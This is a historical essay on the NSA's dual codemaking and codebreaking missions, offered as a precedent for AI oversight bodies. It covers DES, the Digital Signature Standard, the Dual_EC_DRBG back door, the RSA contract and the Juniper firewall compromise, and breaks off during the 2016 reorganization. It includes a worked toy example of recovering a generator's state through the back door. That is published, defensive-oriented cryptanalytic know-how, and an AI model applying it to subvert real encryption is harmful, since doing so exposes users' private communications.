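# The NSA's Two Missions, Securing and Breaking Communications, as a Conflict-of-Interest Precedent for AI Bodies

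## One agency for making and breaking codes, from the 1920s to 2005

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the arm of the US Department of Defense that makes and breaks codes. President Harry Truman created it by secret order in 1952, and it has had a dual mission from the start. Its signals intelligence (SIGINT) mission is to gather intelligence from other parties' signals, including by breaking their codes. Its communications security (COMSEC) mission, which the NSA later called information assurance and now calls cybersecurity, is to protect its own side's communications.

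The two missions draw on the same skills but can conflict. When a mathematician finds a flaw in a widely used cipher, COMSEC staff have a reason to repair it, while SIGINT staff have a reason to leave it in place and exploit it. The conflict is minor while each country relies on its own secret machines, because the NSA can then strengthen American equipment without strengthening anyone else's. It becomes more serious when American banks and foreign ministries buy the same products. Governments now face a related question of whether one public body should both advance AI and regulate or test it. The NSA's history of more than seventy years offers a precedent.

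### The merger and the spread of secrecy

The United States began making and breaking codes together before the NSA existed. After World War I it continued codebreaking in peacetime for the first time and merged that work with the design of codes for its own military. During arms negotiations in 1921, American codebreakers helped their diplomats push Japan to the most it was prepared to concede. In the 1930s William Friedman, the Army's leading codebreaker, and Frank Rowlett, a young cryptanalyst, did the work that led to Sigaba, the cipher machine that protected high-grade American messages in World War II. As far as anyone knows, no enemy ever broke it. Sigaba is good evidence for keeping the two skills together, since people who break ciphers know what a strong one has to withstand.

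The arrangement worked less well for the inventor Edward Hebern, who had patented a rotor machine, which enciphers letters by passing electric current through turning wheels, and hoped to sell it to the government. Friedman broke it in 1921. The Army corrected the machine's weaknesses in its own version but neither shared the changes with Hebern nor paid for the invention. His heirs recovered part of the payment through a lawsuit in the 1950s.

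Whitfield Diffie, a cryptographer, and Susan Landau, a scholar of cybersecurity policy, base a causal argument on this period in their history of American encryption policy, updated in 2007. They begin by contrasting what codemakers and codebreakers need to keep secret. Someone who sends coded messages must hide the key, the secret setting that unlocks them, much as the owner of a safe must hide the combination. The design of the lock can be public, and people still use door locks even though burglars know how they work. A codebreaker must hide the eavesdropping itself, because a target who learns of it will change codes. In 1927, it came out in Parliament that the British government had been reading Soviet messages, and the Soviets replaced their diplomatic codes within a fortnight.

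The argument is that when one organization both makes and breaks codes, the habits of the more secretive job spread to the other. Diffie and Landau call the merger of the two jobs the "apparent cause" of the growing secrecy of all cryptography from the 1920s through the 1960s. They find no significant, openly cryptographic work published in the United States between a 1949 paper by the mathematician Claude Shannon and a 1967 history by the journalist David Kahn.

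"Apparent" is a fair hedge, and some of the best evidence for testing it comes from inside the agency. In *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, a set of then-secret lectures for newcomers, Boak (1981) explained why NSA staff objected to unrestrained academic research on codes. Their main reason was that good American mathematicians would educate the countries whose messages the NSA was trying to read. Boak thought it less likely that the mathematicians' discoveries would endanger American systems. The main reason for restraining civilians was therefore to protect SIGINT, as we would expect if the argument is right.

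But Boak also complained that his colleagues barely knew the COMSEC case for secrecy, though they knew the SIGINT case well. Apart from true one-time systems, which never reuse a key, no American cipher had a proof of security. The NSA approved a design when its own analysts had failed to break it, but it could not be sure that Soviet analysts would fail too. Even an enemy who had stolen the keys might be unable to use them without knowing how the machine worked. The Soviet Union published nothing on its cryptography, so American secrecy was not unusual.

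There were other causes too. Military secrecy of every kind grew over those decades, and there was little commercial demand for cipher machines, which gave outsiders little reason to write about them. A proper test would compare countries that merged the two jobs with countries that kept them separate, and neither Boak's lectures nor the rise of American secrecy can replace that comparison. On this evidence, the merger does little to explain why the United States hid its own machines, since COMSEC staff wanted to hide them anyway. It better explains why the NSA later tried to restrain professors and companies that held no government secrets.

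### The Data Encryption Standard

Those attempts began in the 1970s, when computers created a civilian need for encryption. Corrigan-Gibbs's *Keeping Secrets* recounts a 1977 dispute in which the NSA feared that publications by Stanford researchers would damage intelligence operations. The agency hoped for legal restraints on such research, but according to Diffie and Landau's *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, an expert committee proposed only that authors voluntarily submit papers to the NSA for its opinion.

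The NSA had more influence over standards. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, the US civilian standards agency renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, asked for a cipher to protect sensitive but unclassified government data. According to *Under the Radar* (Landau, 2014), only IBM responded, and only the NSA had the expertise to judge the submission. A modified version of IBM's cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

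Much of the argument over DES concerned the length of its key. Against a well-designed cipher, an attacker can do no better than try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. DES had a 56-bit key, while an earlier IBM design had used 64 bits, so the search was 256 times shorter. A partly declassified NSA history attributes the 56-bit length to a compromise, which Landau interprets as one between IBM and the NSA. Because the selection had happened largely out of public view, many outsiders suspected that the agency had kept the cipher weak enough for its own computers to break.

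Later evidence complicates that suspicion. A paper from the early 1990s showed that the designers had built DES to resist attacks that IBM and the NSA knew about in 1975 but public researchers did not. In July 1998, a special-purpose machine that cost less than $250,000 broke the cipher by searching through its keys. The internal design was therefore stronger than the critics had feared, but the short key was about as vulnerable as they had said. An agency that wanted to protect Americans from everyone except itself might have wanted this combination, but an ordinary compromise between cost and security could also have produced it.

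Boak gives a rare inside view. By 1981 the NSA still saw no attack on DES short of trying all the keys, and its director had endorsed the cipher for some classified messages. Yet Boak's answer to whether the agency could break it was "I don't know; if I did I wouldn't tell you." Either a "yes" or a "no" would have helped outsiders judge how strong a cipher the NSA could break. The dual mission therefore had a drawback even if nobody had weakened anything, because the body best able to vouch for a cipher had an intelligence reason to keep quiet.

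### Congress tries to separate the roles

Distrust of intelligence agencies after the Watergate scandal led to an early division of labor. In November 1977 President Jimmy Carter's administration left the Secretary of Defense in charge of protecting classified and other national security information, and gave the Secretary of Commerce responsibility for the rest. In practice the two kinds of information were hard to separate because telephone networks carry both on the same circuits, and Boak described years of wrangling over who was responsible for what.

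President Ronald Reagan moved responsibility back toward the military. National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), of September 1984, made it federal policy to safeguard "sensitive, but unclassified" information. A follow-up directive put a Defense Department team in charge of protecting that information at every executive agency and its contractors. The policy affected companies that did little or no secret work. Officials from the Air Force, the CIA, the NSA and the FBI visited Mead Data Central, which sold access to legal and news databases, and asked who used its system and whether it would accept monitors. Mead dropped a database of unclassified government research.

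The NSA's director, Lieutenant General William Odom, assured Congress that the agency's role with the private sector was "clearly advisory in nature." But in a top secret 1992 memo, Clinton Brooks, special assistant to a later director, wrote that the NSA had "engineered" NSDD-145 to give its director responsibility for the security of all US information systems and to cut out the civilian standards agency.

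Congress answered with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which gave NIST the job of setting security standards for federal computer systems outside national security. NIST was to draw on the NSA's "technical advice and assistance" where appropriate. Odom had argued against dividing the work. He said the NSA already had the talent and already protected defense computers, and that a second team working on the same problems would be "a wasteful, redundant bureaucracy." The House committee behind the bill replied that setting civilian standards required long dealings with industry and international bodies, in which NIST had 22 years of experience and the NSA had none. The committee also accused the NSA of repeated efforts to stop or control outside work in cryptography.

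Odom had a point about talent, as the resources of the two bodies in 1987 make plain.

| | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, unclassified computer security program | 300 | $40 million |
| NIST, computer security operation | 16 | $1.1 million |

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that carrying out the Act would cost NIST $4 million to $5 million a year. By 1990 NIST's operation had 33 staff and a budget of $1.9 million. The law had given NIST the authority but left the expertise at the NSA, so NIST had to ask the NSA for help.

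NIST and the NSA set the terms of that help in a memorandum they signed in March 1989. NIST agreed to request the NSA's assistance on all matters of cryptographic algorithms and techniques. A working group of six, three from each agency, would review proposed standards before the public saw them. Disputes the members could not settle would go to the secretary of commerce or defense and then, if necessary, to the president. The NSA could not outvote NIST, but it could hold up a proposal in private for as long as its three members were unsatisfied, and NIST had few specialists of its own to argue against them.

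Congress's auditors and technology advisers objected that the memorandum gave the NSA more authority than the Act was meant to allow. Raymond Kammer, the acting NIST director who had negotiated it, disagreed, saying that the NSA's managers fully understood the law and that there was no reason to doubt their willingness to carry it out.

### The Digital Signature Standard

The working group's first big task, a federal standard for digital signatures, tested that confidence. A digital signature lets the recipient of an electronic document check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. In 1989 NIST proposed RSA, a method named after its inventors, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. RSA was already an accepted industry standard, and twelve years of public attacks had not broken it. The same mathematics could also encrypt messages, which mattered a great deal to the NSA.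 A federal standard for RSA signatures would have helped to spread RSA encryption.

Kammer, on NIST's side, gave another reason for dropping RSA. He argued that the system for managing public keys would make it unwieldy, though any widely used signature standard would need such a system. Minutes of the group's meetings, which Landau uses at length, show the NIST members pressing for a quick decision and the NSA members delaying one. By July 1990, after 18 meetings in 13 months, the NIST members had lost patience: "We're not getting anywhere; these issues aren't technical, they're policy."

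The NSA had by then put forward its own algorithm, designed by its employee David Kravitz, and justified the choice in a top secret paper. NIST proposed the algorithm publicly in 1991. Industry complained that it would not work with the signatures already in use. Researchers at Bell Labs had shown that the proposed key size of 512 bits was not particularly secure. Checking a signature took roughly ten times as long as with RSA, though NIST pointed out that making one was about 25 times faster. After the public objections, NIST allowed keys of up to 1,024 bits, and in May 1994 the government adopted the algorithm as the Digital Signature Standard.

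NIST's director, John Lyons, told Congress in 1992 that the NSA was not in control. He said that NIST consulted the NSA as the law required, and that both agencies knew NIST made the decisions. Internal papers obtained through freedom-of-information litigation cast doubt on his account. In January 1990, the NIST members of the working group had written that reconciling the needs of the NSA, NIST and the public through such a group was difficult, if not impossible. Lynn McNulty, then NIST's associate director for computer security, later recalled that the technical staff had felt "slowrolled."

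Diffie and Landau conclude that the NSA was making the decisions on civilian cryptography, against the wishes of Congress. This is more accurate than Lyons's answer, at least for signatures, but it makes NIST sound more helpless than it was. In 1988 NIST had renewed DES over the NSA's objections, with the support of angry banks, and public criticism led to longer signature keys. Kammer shared the NSA's worries about encryption, doubted that NIST was equipped for the work, and joined Clinton Brooks in urging the FBI to take the problem seriously, so pressure doesn't fully explain why Kammer gave way. The NSA got its way most easily when the discussion was private and NIST's leaders already partly agreed with it.

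### The NSA as a protector of private communications

The agency also used export controls to hold back civilian encryption. American law treated most cryptographic products as munitions, and the State Department relied mainly on the NSA's advice in licensing them. The controls formally applied only to sales abroad. But Diffie and Landau point out that computer companies made more than half their sales there, and that producing separate strong and weak versions was expensive and awkward, so many customers at home got weak encryption too. In 1992 the government agreed to make approval easy for products with 40-bit keys, which a personal computer could then break in about a month.

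Allowing the public even encryption that took a month per message to break was a concession for the NSA. An agency that intercepts traffic in bulk has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording, and even weak encryption disrupts this sorting if enough people use it. The conflict between the NSA's two missions therefore extended well beyond the strongest ciphers, to ordinary products that the military would not have trusted.

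In 1993 the government tried to promote strong encryption while keeping the ability to decrypt calls. The NSA designed a system for telephones, called Clipper, in which federal agencies would hold copies of the keys. NIST made Clipper a federal standard even though almost all of the 320 public comments were hostile, but few people bought it.

But the NSA's conduct began to change in the mid-1990s. Landau dates the first public sign to a standards meeting in 1995. Employees of the company that sold RSA were casting doubt on a rival method, elliptic-curve cryptography, which gives comparable security with much shorter keys. An NSA representative left to make a phone call, then returned and announced that the agency considered the method secure enough for communications among all US government agencies. NSA staff normally said almost nothing at such meetings, and the statement tipped the decision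 in favor of elliptic-curve cryptography.

The NSA's working group with NIST changed too. The NSA's point of contact was officially supposed to come from its security side, but SIGINT staff had been filling the role. In September 1997 Brian Snow, a technical director from the security side, became co-chair. That year NIST opened a public competition, which allowed foreign entrants, for a successor to DES called the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). NIST ran the contest, and the NSA tested the candidates' security and speed. NIST chose as finalists the five candidates that outside cryptographers considered strongest, and two Belgians designed the winner. The Commerce Department approved it in November 2001, two months after the attacks of September 11, and the administration did not publicly oppose it. By then the NSA had also accepted the looser export rules of 2000.

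In June 2003 the NSA approved AES for protecting classified information in products the agency had certified. In 2005 it endorsed Suite B, a fuller set of public algorithms for encrypting messages, exchanging keys and checking signatures. The old policy of keeping designs secret and reserving them for privileged users had become a handicap. The approvals are stronger evidence of the agency's intent than its statements, because it was trusting American secrets to ciphers that anyone in the world could study and use.

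The agency had practical reasons to change. Defense budgets fell after the Cold War, and new rules pushed the military toward commercial products, so those products had to be good. American forces were also fighting alongside temporary partners and needed to talk securely with them without handing over secret equipment. Companies were losing trade secrets to foreign intruders. Landau adds that the NSA was shifting its intelligence effort toward breaking into computers, and that giving way on export controls helped it bargain for the money to do so. Because it could collect messages on those computers before encryption or after decryption, better public ciphers did less harm to its signals intelligence.

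Landau thinks the protective work is unlikely to have been a decoy, because the NSA seems to have used its break-in tools against selected targets, while AES and Suite B could protect everyone else. The account of motives relies on conversations with the NSA's own security officials, who had good reason to describe their work favorably, but the approvals themselves are public record. It is also public record that in the same years the NSA supplied NIST with Dual_EC_DRBG, the suspect random-number generator that entered a federal standard in 2006.

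## Dual_EC_DRBG: a suspect random-number standard, 2004 to 2015

Encryption protects a message only if nobody can guess the key, and computers make keys from random numbers. A computer can gather only a little true randomness from physical events, so it uses that as the secret input to a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that turns a short input into a long sequence that should be unpredictable. The same input always gives the same sequence, so anyone who learns the generator's internal state can compute all its later numbers, and the keys made from them, without breaking the cipher.

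Some of a random-number generator's output is public. When a browser opens a secure web page, the server sends a few random numbers unencrypted to make the connection unique, then draws secret numbers from the same generator to set up the encryption. According to Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, the most important design goal is that nobody should be able to predict some outputs from others. Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) does not meet this goal, because anyone who holds a certain secret number can make such predictions.

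### How the back door works

Dual EC does arithmetic with points on an elliptic curve. Each point is a pair of whole numbers (x, y) for which y² and x³ + ax + b leave the same remainder when divided by a fixed prime. Two points can be added to get another point, and sQ means the sum of s copies of the point Q. Computing sQ from s and Q is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from Q and sQ on a curve of realistic size.

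The standard fixes a curve and two points on it, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number s, its state. Writing x(…) for the x-coordinate of a point, each step works like this:

- output = x(sQ)
- next state = x(sP)

An outsider who sees the output can use the curve's equation to recover the point sQ, but this should not help in finding sP. The exception is someone who knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can multiply the recovered point by d:

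d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the next state, so a single output gives away all the later ones.

A curve small enough to check by hand shows how the attack works. Take y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, with Q = (5, 1) and d = 5, which makes P = 5Q = (9, 16). Suppose the state is 4. Then 4Q = (3, 1), and the generator outputs 3. The attacker sees only the 3. Putting x = 3 into the equation gives y² = 35, which is 1 modulo 17, so y is 1 or 16. The attacker picks (3, 1), multiplies it by 5 to get (5, 1), and learns that the next state is 5. The attacker can then run the generator. The next output is x(5Q) = 9, the state after that is x(5P) = 16, and the output after that is x(16Q) = 10. Picking (3, 16) instead would have led to (5, 16), which has the same x-coordinate and so gives the same state.

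The real generator makes the attack slightly harder by dropping 16 of the 256 bits of each x-coordinate before output. The attacker has to try at most 65,536 values for the missing bits. About half of these match no point on the curve, and the attacker can find the right one among the rest by comparing the predictions from each with the generator's next output.

The generator's security then depends on who chose the points. A designer can pick d first and derive the points from it, or can prove that they don't know d by putting a published string through a scrambling function and using the result as the x-coordinate of Q. An outsider could not tell from the points or the generator's output whether a designer had kept d.

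### The road to a federal standard

Dual EC came from the NSA. It was already in a draft standard of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) when John Kelsey joined NIST and took up the project in 2003. NIST developed its own version of the standard in parallel. In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015), Kelsey said that the NSA had provided two of the four generators in the NIST document. Readers at the time could not have known this, because none of the standards listed an author for Dual EC (Project Bullrun, *Where does Dual EC come from?*, 2014).

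In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop that summer, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key." Anyone who knows that private key can use the back door. Johnson added that Q could also be generated like a standard base point, but "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it." Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not caught the significance.

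Other people on the ANSI committee did see the problem. In January 2005, Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom applied for a patent that covered both using the back door and avoiding it. Niels Ferguson, a Microsoft cryptographer, reported the attack to the committee in 2005, according to Bernstein and colleagues, who cite Kelsey. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for federal certification. It also thought it reasonable to let other users generate their own points.

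NIST put instructions for generating other points in an appendix, but advised there against using them. Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* quotes a rule that products needing federal certification "shall" use the listed points. A company that sold to the government therefore had no practical alternative to the NSA's Q.

Academics had also found a more ordinary flaw. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, sent NIST a paper showing that the output was measurably biased. He called the practical impact modest but thought the flaw unacceptable in a generator of this type, whose only appeal was its supposedly firm mathematical basis. Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, in the Netherlands, improved the attack in May and called the generator insecure. The obvious fix was to output far fewer bits at each step, which would also have closed the back door. NIST adopted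 the standard in June 2006 without correcting the bias.

NIST seems to have acted more out of deference to the NSA than complicity. It had agreed in 1989 to seek the NSA's help on all cryptographic algorithms, and Kelsey said it still relied on the NSA for expertise in elliptic curves. In an internal draft, he wrote "I'm really blowing smoke here" beside a passage on Dual EC's security and asked for someone who understood the attacks to rescue him. In a 2013 email, *how could ECC params be subverted & other*, Kelsey recalled that he had not thought his colleagues were slipping in anything weak. He expected accidental mistakes from other parts of the federal government, but not sabotage.

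A March 2007 revision made the back door easier to exploit. The 2006 version let a program mix extra input, such as the time, into the state at each request. This often broke the link between one output and the next state, even for an attacker who could guess the input. The revision restored the link by adding another state update at the end of each request. NIST's official reason was to protect earlier output from anyone who stole the current state, although a simpler and faster change would have done that without helping an attacker. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* leaves open whether anyone intended the effect.

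The wider public learned of the problem in August 2007, when Ferguson and Dan Shumow, also of Microsoft, gave a short conference talk on the "possibility of a back door." They did not accuse anyone of planting it. Schneier (2007), in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, told readers not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST wrote to Schneier that it was not withdrawing the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone had, or ever would have, the secret numbers. But NIST had little reason to expect such evidence, because whoever held d could use it without leaving a trace.

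### The RSA contract and the withdrawal

Most cryptographers assumed the matter was closed, because they could not see why anyone would choose a generator that was about a hundred times slower than its rivals even with every known optimization. But in 2004 RSA Security, a leading American encryption company, had made Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, a code library that other companies built into their products. By August 2013, according to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013), 66 of the 401 implementations that NIST had validated under the standard included Dual EC, though many would have used another generator by default.

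On September 5, 2013, the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described the NSA's SIGINT Enabling Project, which had a budget of $250 million a year and aimed to make commercial products exploitable, partly by influencing standards. The *Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness Shumow and Ferguson found. The agency had privately called its push for the standard "a challenge in finesse." Benton's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* quotes the leaked claim that the NSA "became the sole editor."

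A possible reason for RSA's choice emerged in December. Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, cited two sources who said RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year. Several current and former employees said government officials had misled the company by presenting the generator as a secure advance.

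In a statement reproduced in Schneier on Security's *NSA Spying*, RSA "categorically" denied having a secret contract to adopt a "known flawed" generator. That denial does not rule out a contract for a generator that RSA believed to be sound. RSA's chairman later said that making Dual EC the default had helped customers meet federal certification requirements. The timing casts a little doubt on this explanation, since RSA chose Dual EC two years before NIST approved it, though the company may have been preparing for the standard.

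NIST advised against using Dual EC as soon as the Snowden reports appeared. In April 2014 it removed Dual EC from the draft of a revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014), and in June 2015 it issued the final version with the three other generators. NIST did not accuse the NSA of planting a back door in either announcement.

### Testing the attack on real software

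Real protocols reveal only limited amounts of random output, which could have made the back door hard to use in practice. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, tested it on four libraries that implement TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages. They did not know d for the standard points, so they generated new points for which they knew d and substituted them in each library. They then measured how long a small computing cluster took to recover the generator's state.

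| Library | Worst-case time | What determined the time |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 0.04 minutes | Two public values together revealed a full block of output |
| BSAFE for Java | About 64 minutes | The attacker saw 28 bytes and had to guess 4 more |
| Microsoft SChannel | 63 to 183 minutes | Attacks were faster if the attacker had seen an earlier connection |
| OpenSSL, after a repair | 0.02 to 83 minutes, or longer | The attacker had to guess the extra input mixed into the state |

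The certified version of OpenSSL had a bug that stopped it from running with Dual EC switched on, so probably nobody had used it that way, and the researchers had to fix the bug before attacking the library. The other attacks worked on functioning products. About a thousand processors would have cut most of the attack times to under a minute, and an eavesdropper could record traffic and decrypt it years later. In some configurations the attack also exposed the server's long-term signing key, which would let the attacker impersonate the server.

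BSAFE also contained Extended Random, a proposed addition to TLS. An NSA employee co-wrote the proposal, and the Defense Department paid for the work. The addition made each side of a connection send more unencrypted random data, which could cut the computation needed for the Dual EC attack by a factor of 65,536. Project Bullrun's *Extended Random* (2014) found no way that it improved security, and acknowledged that the NSA might have wanted to make attacks easier or might have wrongly believed that the change made TLS safer.

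The researchers had studied a copy of BSAFE in which Extended Random was switched off, which weakened the case that it mattered. In 2017 it was found working in ordinary Canon office printers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, who had worked on the experiment, argued in Cryptography Engineering's *The strange story of “Extended Random”* that RSA had therefore shipped the feature in commercial products, not just in special government versions.

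### Juniper and the changed lock

The NSA has a term, "nobody but us," for a weakness that only it can exploit. Dual EC fits the term only in part. An outsider cannot calculate d, but one who can edit a product's code can replace Q, as happened at Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment.

In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018), Checkoway, Maskiewicz, Garman and colleagues reconstructed the case from dozens of versions of ScreenOS, the operating system of Juniper's NetScreen firewalls. In October 2008 Juniper added Dual EC with its own Q. It intended to run the output through a second generator, which would have hidden the raw numbers from an attacker, but because of a programming error the second generator never ran. In the same release, Juniper lengthened a public random value from 20 bytes to 32. Recovering the generator's state takes about 26 bytes, so the longer value made the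 attack possible.

In 2012 someone gained access to Juniper's source code and replaced the company's Q, changing little more than that constant and the matching value in a self-test. If the intruder had generated the new Q from a known d, as seems likely, they could decrypt connections that companies and government offices believed to be private. Juniper shipped the altered code for more than three years. In October 2013, after the Snowden reports, it wrongly assured customers that it used its own points and that the second generator protected them.

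Juniper announced the "unauthorized code" in December 2015. Its first repair restored the old Q, and the company agreed to remove Dual EC only after press coverage of the researchers' findings. It has never explained how it generated that Q or why it chose the algorithm. The researchers checked their analysis by buying a Juniper device, installing a Q for which they knew d, and decrypting the device's connections from recorded traffic.

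Nobody has publicly proved who made the 2012 change. In *Dual_EC_DRBG with Justin Schuh and Matthew Green* (2024), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, a host blamed APT5, a Chinese hacking group. Schuh, a former NSA employee, objected that an intruder with access to the source code could have inserted anything. He was right, but most other insertions would have been easier to notice, because the altered generator's output looked just as random as before and no test of it could have exposed the change. The federal government used Juniper's products, so a weakness that may have begun as a SIGINT tool left American systems open to someone else.

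### Did the NSA intend a back door?

No one has published d for the standard points or publicly shown that the NSA holds it, so the evidence of intent is circumstantial.

Richard George, technical director of the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate (its COMSEC side) from 2003 to 2011, gave the fullest innocent explanation in a 2014 talk. He said the agency needed the generator in the standard because it wanted to use it itself. He had expected no one else to adopt it, because "it looks ugly, it's really slow," and had told the standard's authors that other users could choose their own parameters. As the podcast's hosts retell the talk, the points came from a stream of random numbers that the NSA produces for many purposes, including nuclear command and control. Schuh adds that the agency had already built the generator into hardware around the world.

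Some of the record fits this story. The NSA told the ANSI committee that existing devices used its points and that others might generate their own. Michael Wertheimer, the agency's research director, wrote in 2015 that the cost of replacing the algorithm in Defense Department systems had not been a good enough reason to keep supporting it after 2007, and he called the failure to drop that support "regrettable." The Defense Department also reviewed Certicom's patent application, which described the back door in detail, and recommended against keeping it secret. Schneier himself thought in 2007 that Dual EC made no sense as a trap door because it was public and rather obvious. Schuh similarly argues that the agency would rather leave a capability unused than get caught, and that it would not expose its own defensive staff in this way.

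George's account explains why the NSA wanted its Q to be acceptable, but not why everyone else had to have it. NIST could have recommended a new, verifiable Q and kept the NSA's as an option for old equipment. The account also doesn't explain why the agency forbade Johnson to discuss such a Q. Schuh answers that the NSA never explains its designs. The history of DES gives him some support, because secrecy there had concealed a change that strengthened the cipher. But the origin of the numbers doesn't settle the matter either. If Johnson was right, the NSA calculated Q from a random number that was the private key, and whoever ran the calculation could have kept that key.

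The reported payment to RSA is even harder to reconcile with George's story. An agency that expected no outsiders to use a slow, ugly generator had no obvious reason to pay for making it the default in a commercial library. Together with the leaked memos, the payment makes a deliberate back door the more likely explanation. Schuh doubts the documents' context and authenticity. Kelsey acknowledged in 2013 that leaked papers and news stories can be wrong, though he thought sabotage was "the way to bet." George said in 2014 that he had challenged critics to generate their own parameters and recover the state in practice, and that no one had done it, but Checkoway and colleagues had posted their results the month before.

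George may still have told the truth as he knew it. Green suggests that a small group inside the NSA could have designed the generator, kept its purpose secret, and let colleagues on the security side promote it in good faith. Schuh rejects this because, in his experience, the SIGINT side did not do the security side's work. The public record doesn't show which of them is right. If Green is, the security staff's sincerity helped the scheme, because Kelsey accepted the points from people he had no reason to distrust.

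## Splitting or merging the NSA's missions, 2013 to 2026

### Trust in NIST

NIST could withdraw Dual EC quickly, but keeping its place as the world's main supplier of encryption standards looked harder, because it had approved an intelligence agency's generator without being able to evaluate it. In *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, Kostyuk and Landau (2022) asked whether other countries and companies had turned elsewhere for standards and, if not, why not.

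Kostyuk and Landau based their qualitative study on NIST's records, public comments on its reforms, and interviews, mostly from 2018 to 2020, with NIST staff, academic cryptographers, a Google engineer and a manager at the European Union's cybersecurity agency. They did not survey users or count the products that dropped NIST's algorithms.

Kostyuk and Landau found that no credible rival to NIST had emerged. When NIST asked for algorithms that could withstand attacks by quantum computers, it received 82 submissions from residents of 25 countries. They attribute this partly to NIST's reforms and partly to a lack of alternatives. Federal agencies often have to use NIST's standards, so any algorithm it picks has a large market. European governments tend to treat cryptography as a matter of national security, which EU treaties leave to each member state. Several senior European cryptographers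 said that Germany, France and Britain had opposed a joint effort. Japan recommends its own ciphers, but few people elsewhere use them. Other countries don't trust China or Russia to set standards, although both have the mathematicians to do it.

After 2013, some cryptographers began to doubt the elliptic curves that the NSA had generated for NIST in the 1990s, although nobody has found a weakness in them. Google chose a curve designed by Daniel J. Bernstein, who later helped reconstruct the Dual EC affair, and that curve became the unofficial standard for secure web connections. The International Organization for Standardization rejected two NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, after the agency repeatedly refused to explain the security reasoning behind their design.

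Many of the people interviewed had worked for NIST, advised it or taken part in its contests, and Landau had served on its advisory board. The study is therefore better evidence that people kept working with NIST than that they trusted it. One senior cryptographer said that an algorithm NIST chooses is "used all over the world," so even someone who doubted NIST had a good reason to enter its contests. The exceptions suggest that people became warier of the NSA's own designs when they had alternatives.

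### The review group and NIST's new rules

In August 2013 President Barack Obama set up a five-member group to review American surveillance. Its members included Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser, and Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA. In *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (Clarke, Morell and colleagues, 2013), the group recommended that the NSA become purely a foreign intelligence organization and that its Information Assurance Directorate, which did the COMSEC work, become a separate agency within the Defense Department.

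Clarke and colleagues reasoned that the NSA can secretly order American military units to repair a flaw while the agency goes on using the flaw against others, but it can't give civilian companies such orders. To protect civilian systems, defenders have to tell many owners about a repair, and adversaries will usually hear of it too. They also thought that senior managers would notice a successful interception more readily than steady defensive work. The experts they consulted doubted that the NSA was committed to defense at all.

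The group acknowledged that people learn from doing both jobs and said the two staffs must keep working together after a split. It would have preferred to move the defenders to the Department of Homeland Security, but expected Congress to resist taking them out of the defense budget.

The group wanted the government to "fully support and not undermine" the creation of encryption standards. It also wrote that it knew of no flaw the government had created in widely available commercial software that exposed users to criminals or foreign governments. The White House released the report on December 18, two days before Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA. By then, Juniper had been shipping firewalls with an altered Dual EC constant for more than a year. The group's assurance was unreliable even though its members had access to classified briefings.

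Obama did not adopt the split, and the directorate stayed within the NSA. His main speech on surveillance, in January 2014, dealt largely with telephone records and did not mention encryption standards.

NIST did more to change its own conduct. Its internal review found that staff had asked whether anyone had corrupted Dual EC and had seen no evidence of it, but had not considered whether this was possible. In 2014 a committee of outside experts advised NIST to hire enough specialists to assess the NSA's advice and, where necessary, reject it. One member, RSA co-inventor Ronald Rivest, wanted the two agencies to put all their communication about standards in writing and on the public record.

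NIST's revised rules, issued in 2016, were a partial remedy. According to Kostyuk and Landau, contributors must submit proposals in writing, and NIST must disclose when the NSA has designed something, even if the law keeps individual employees' names secret. Under these rules, readers of the Dual EC standard would have known that the NSA designed the generator. NIST is still legally required to consult the NSA, and Bernstein did not believe that private channels between them had closed. NIST's larger staff of cryptographers may matter more than the new rules. It had four when it approved Dual EC and more than three times as many by 2019, so it is less likely to have to rely on the NSA's assurances about a design.

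### The merger of 2016 and the new directorate of 2019

The NSA did the opposite of what the review group advised. Its director, Admiral Michael Rogers, merged the SIGINT and information assurance directorates into a single operations directorate as part of NSA21, a reorganization announced in February 2016. emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016) objected that the intelligence committees should not be the only ones to review, mostly in secret, a decision with such lasting effects on cybersecurity.

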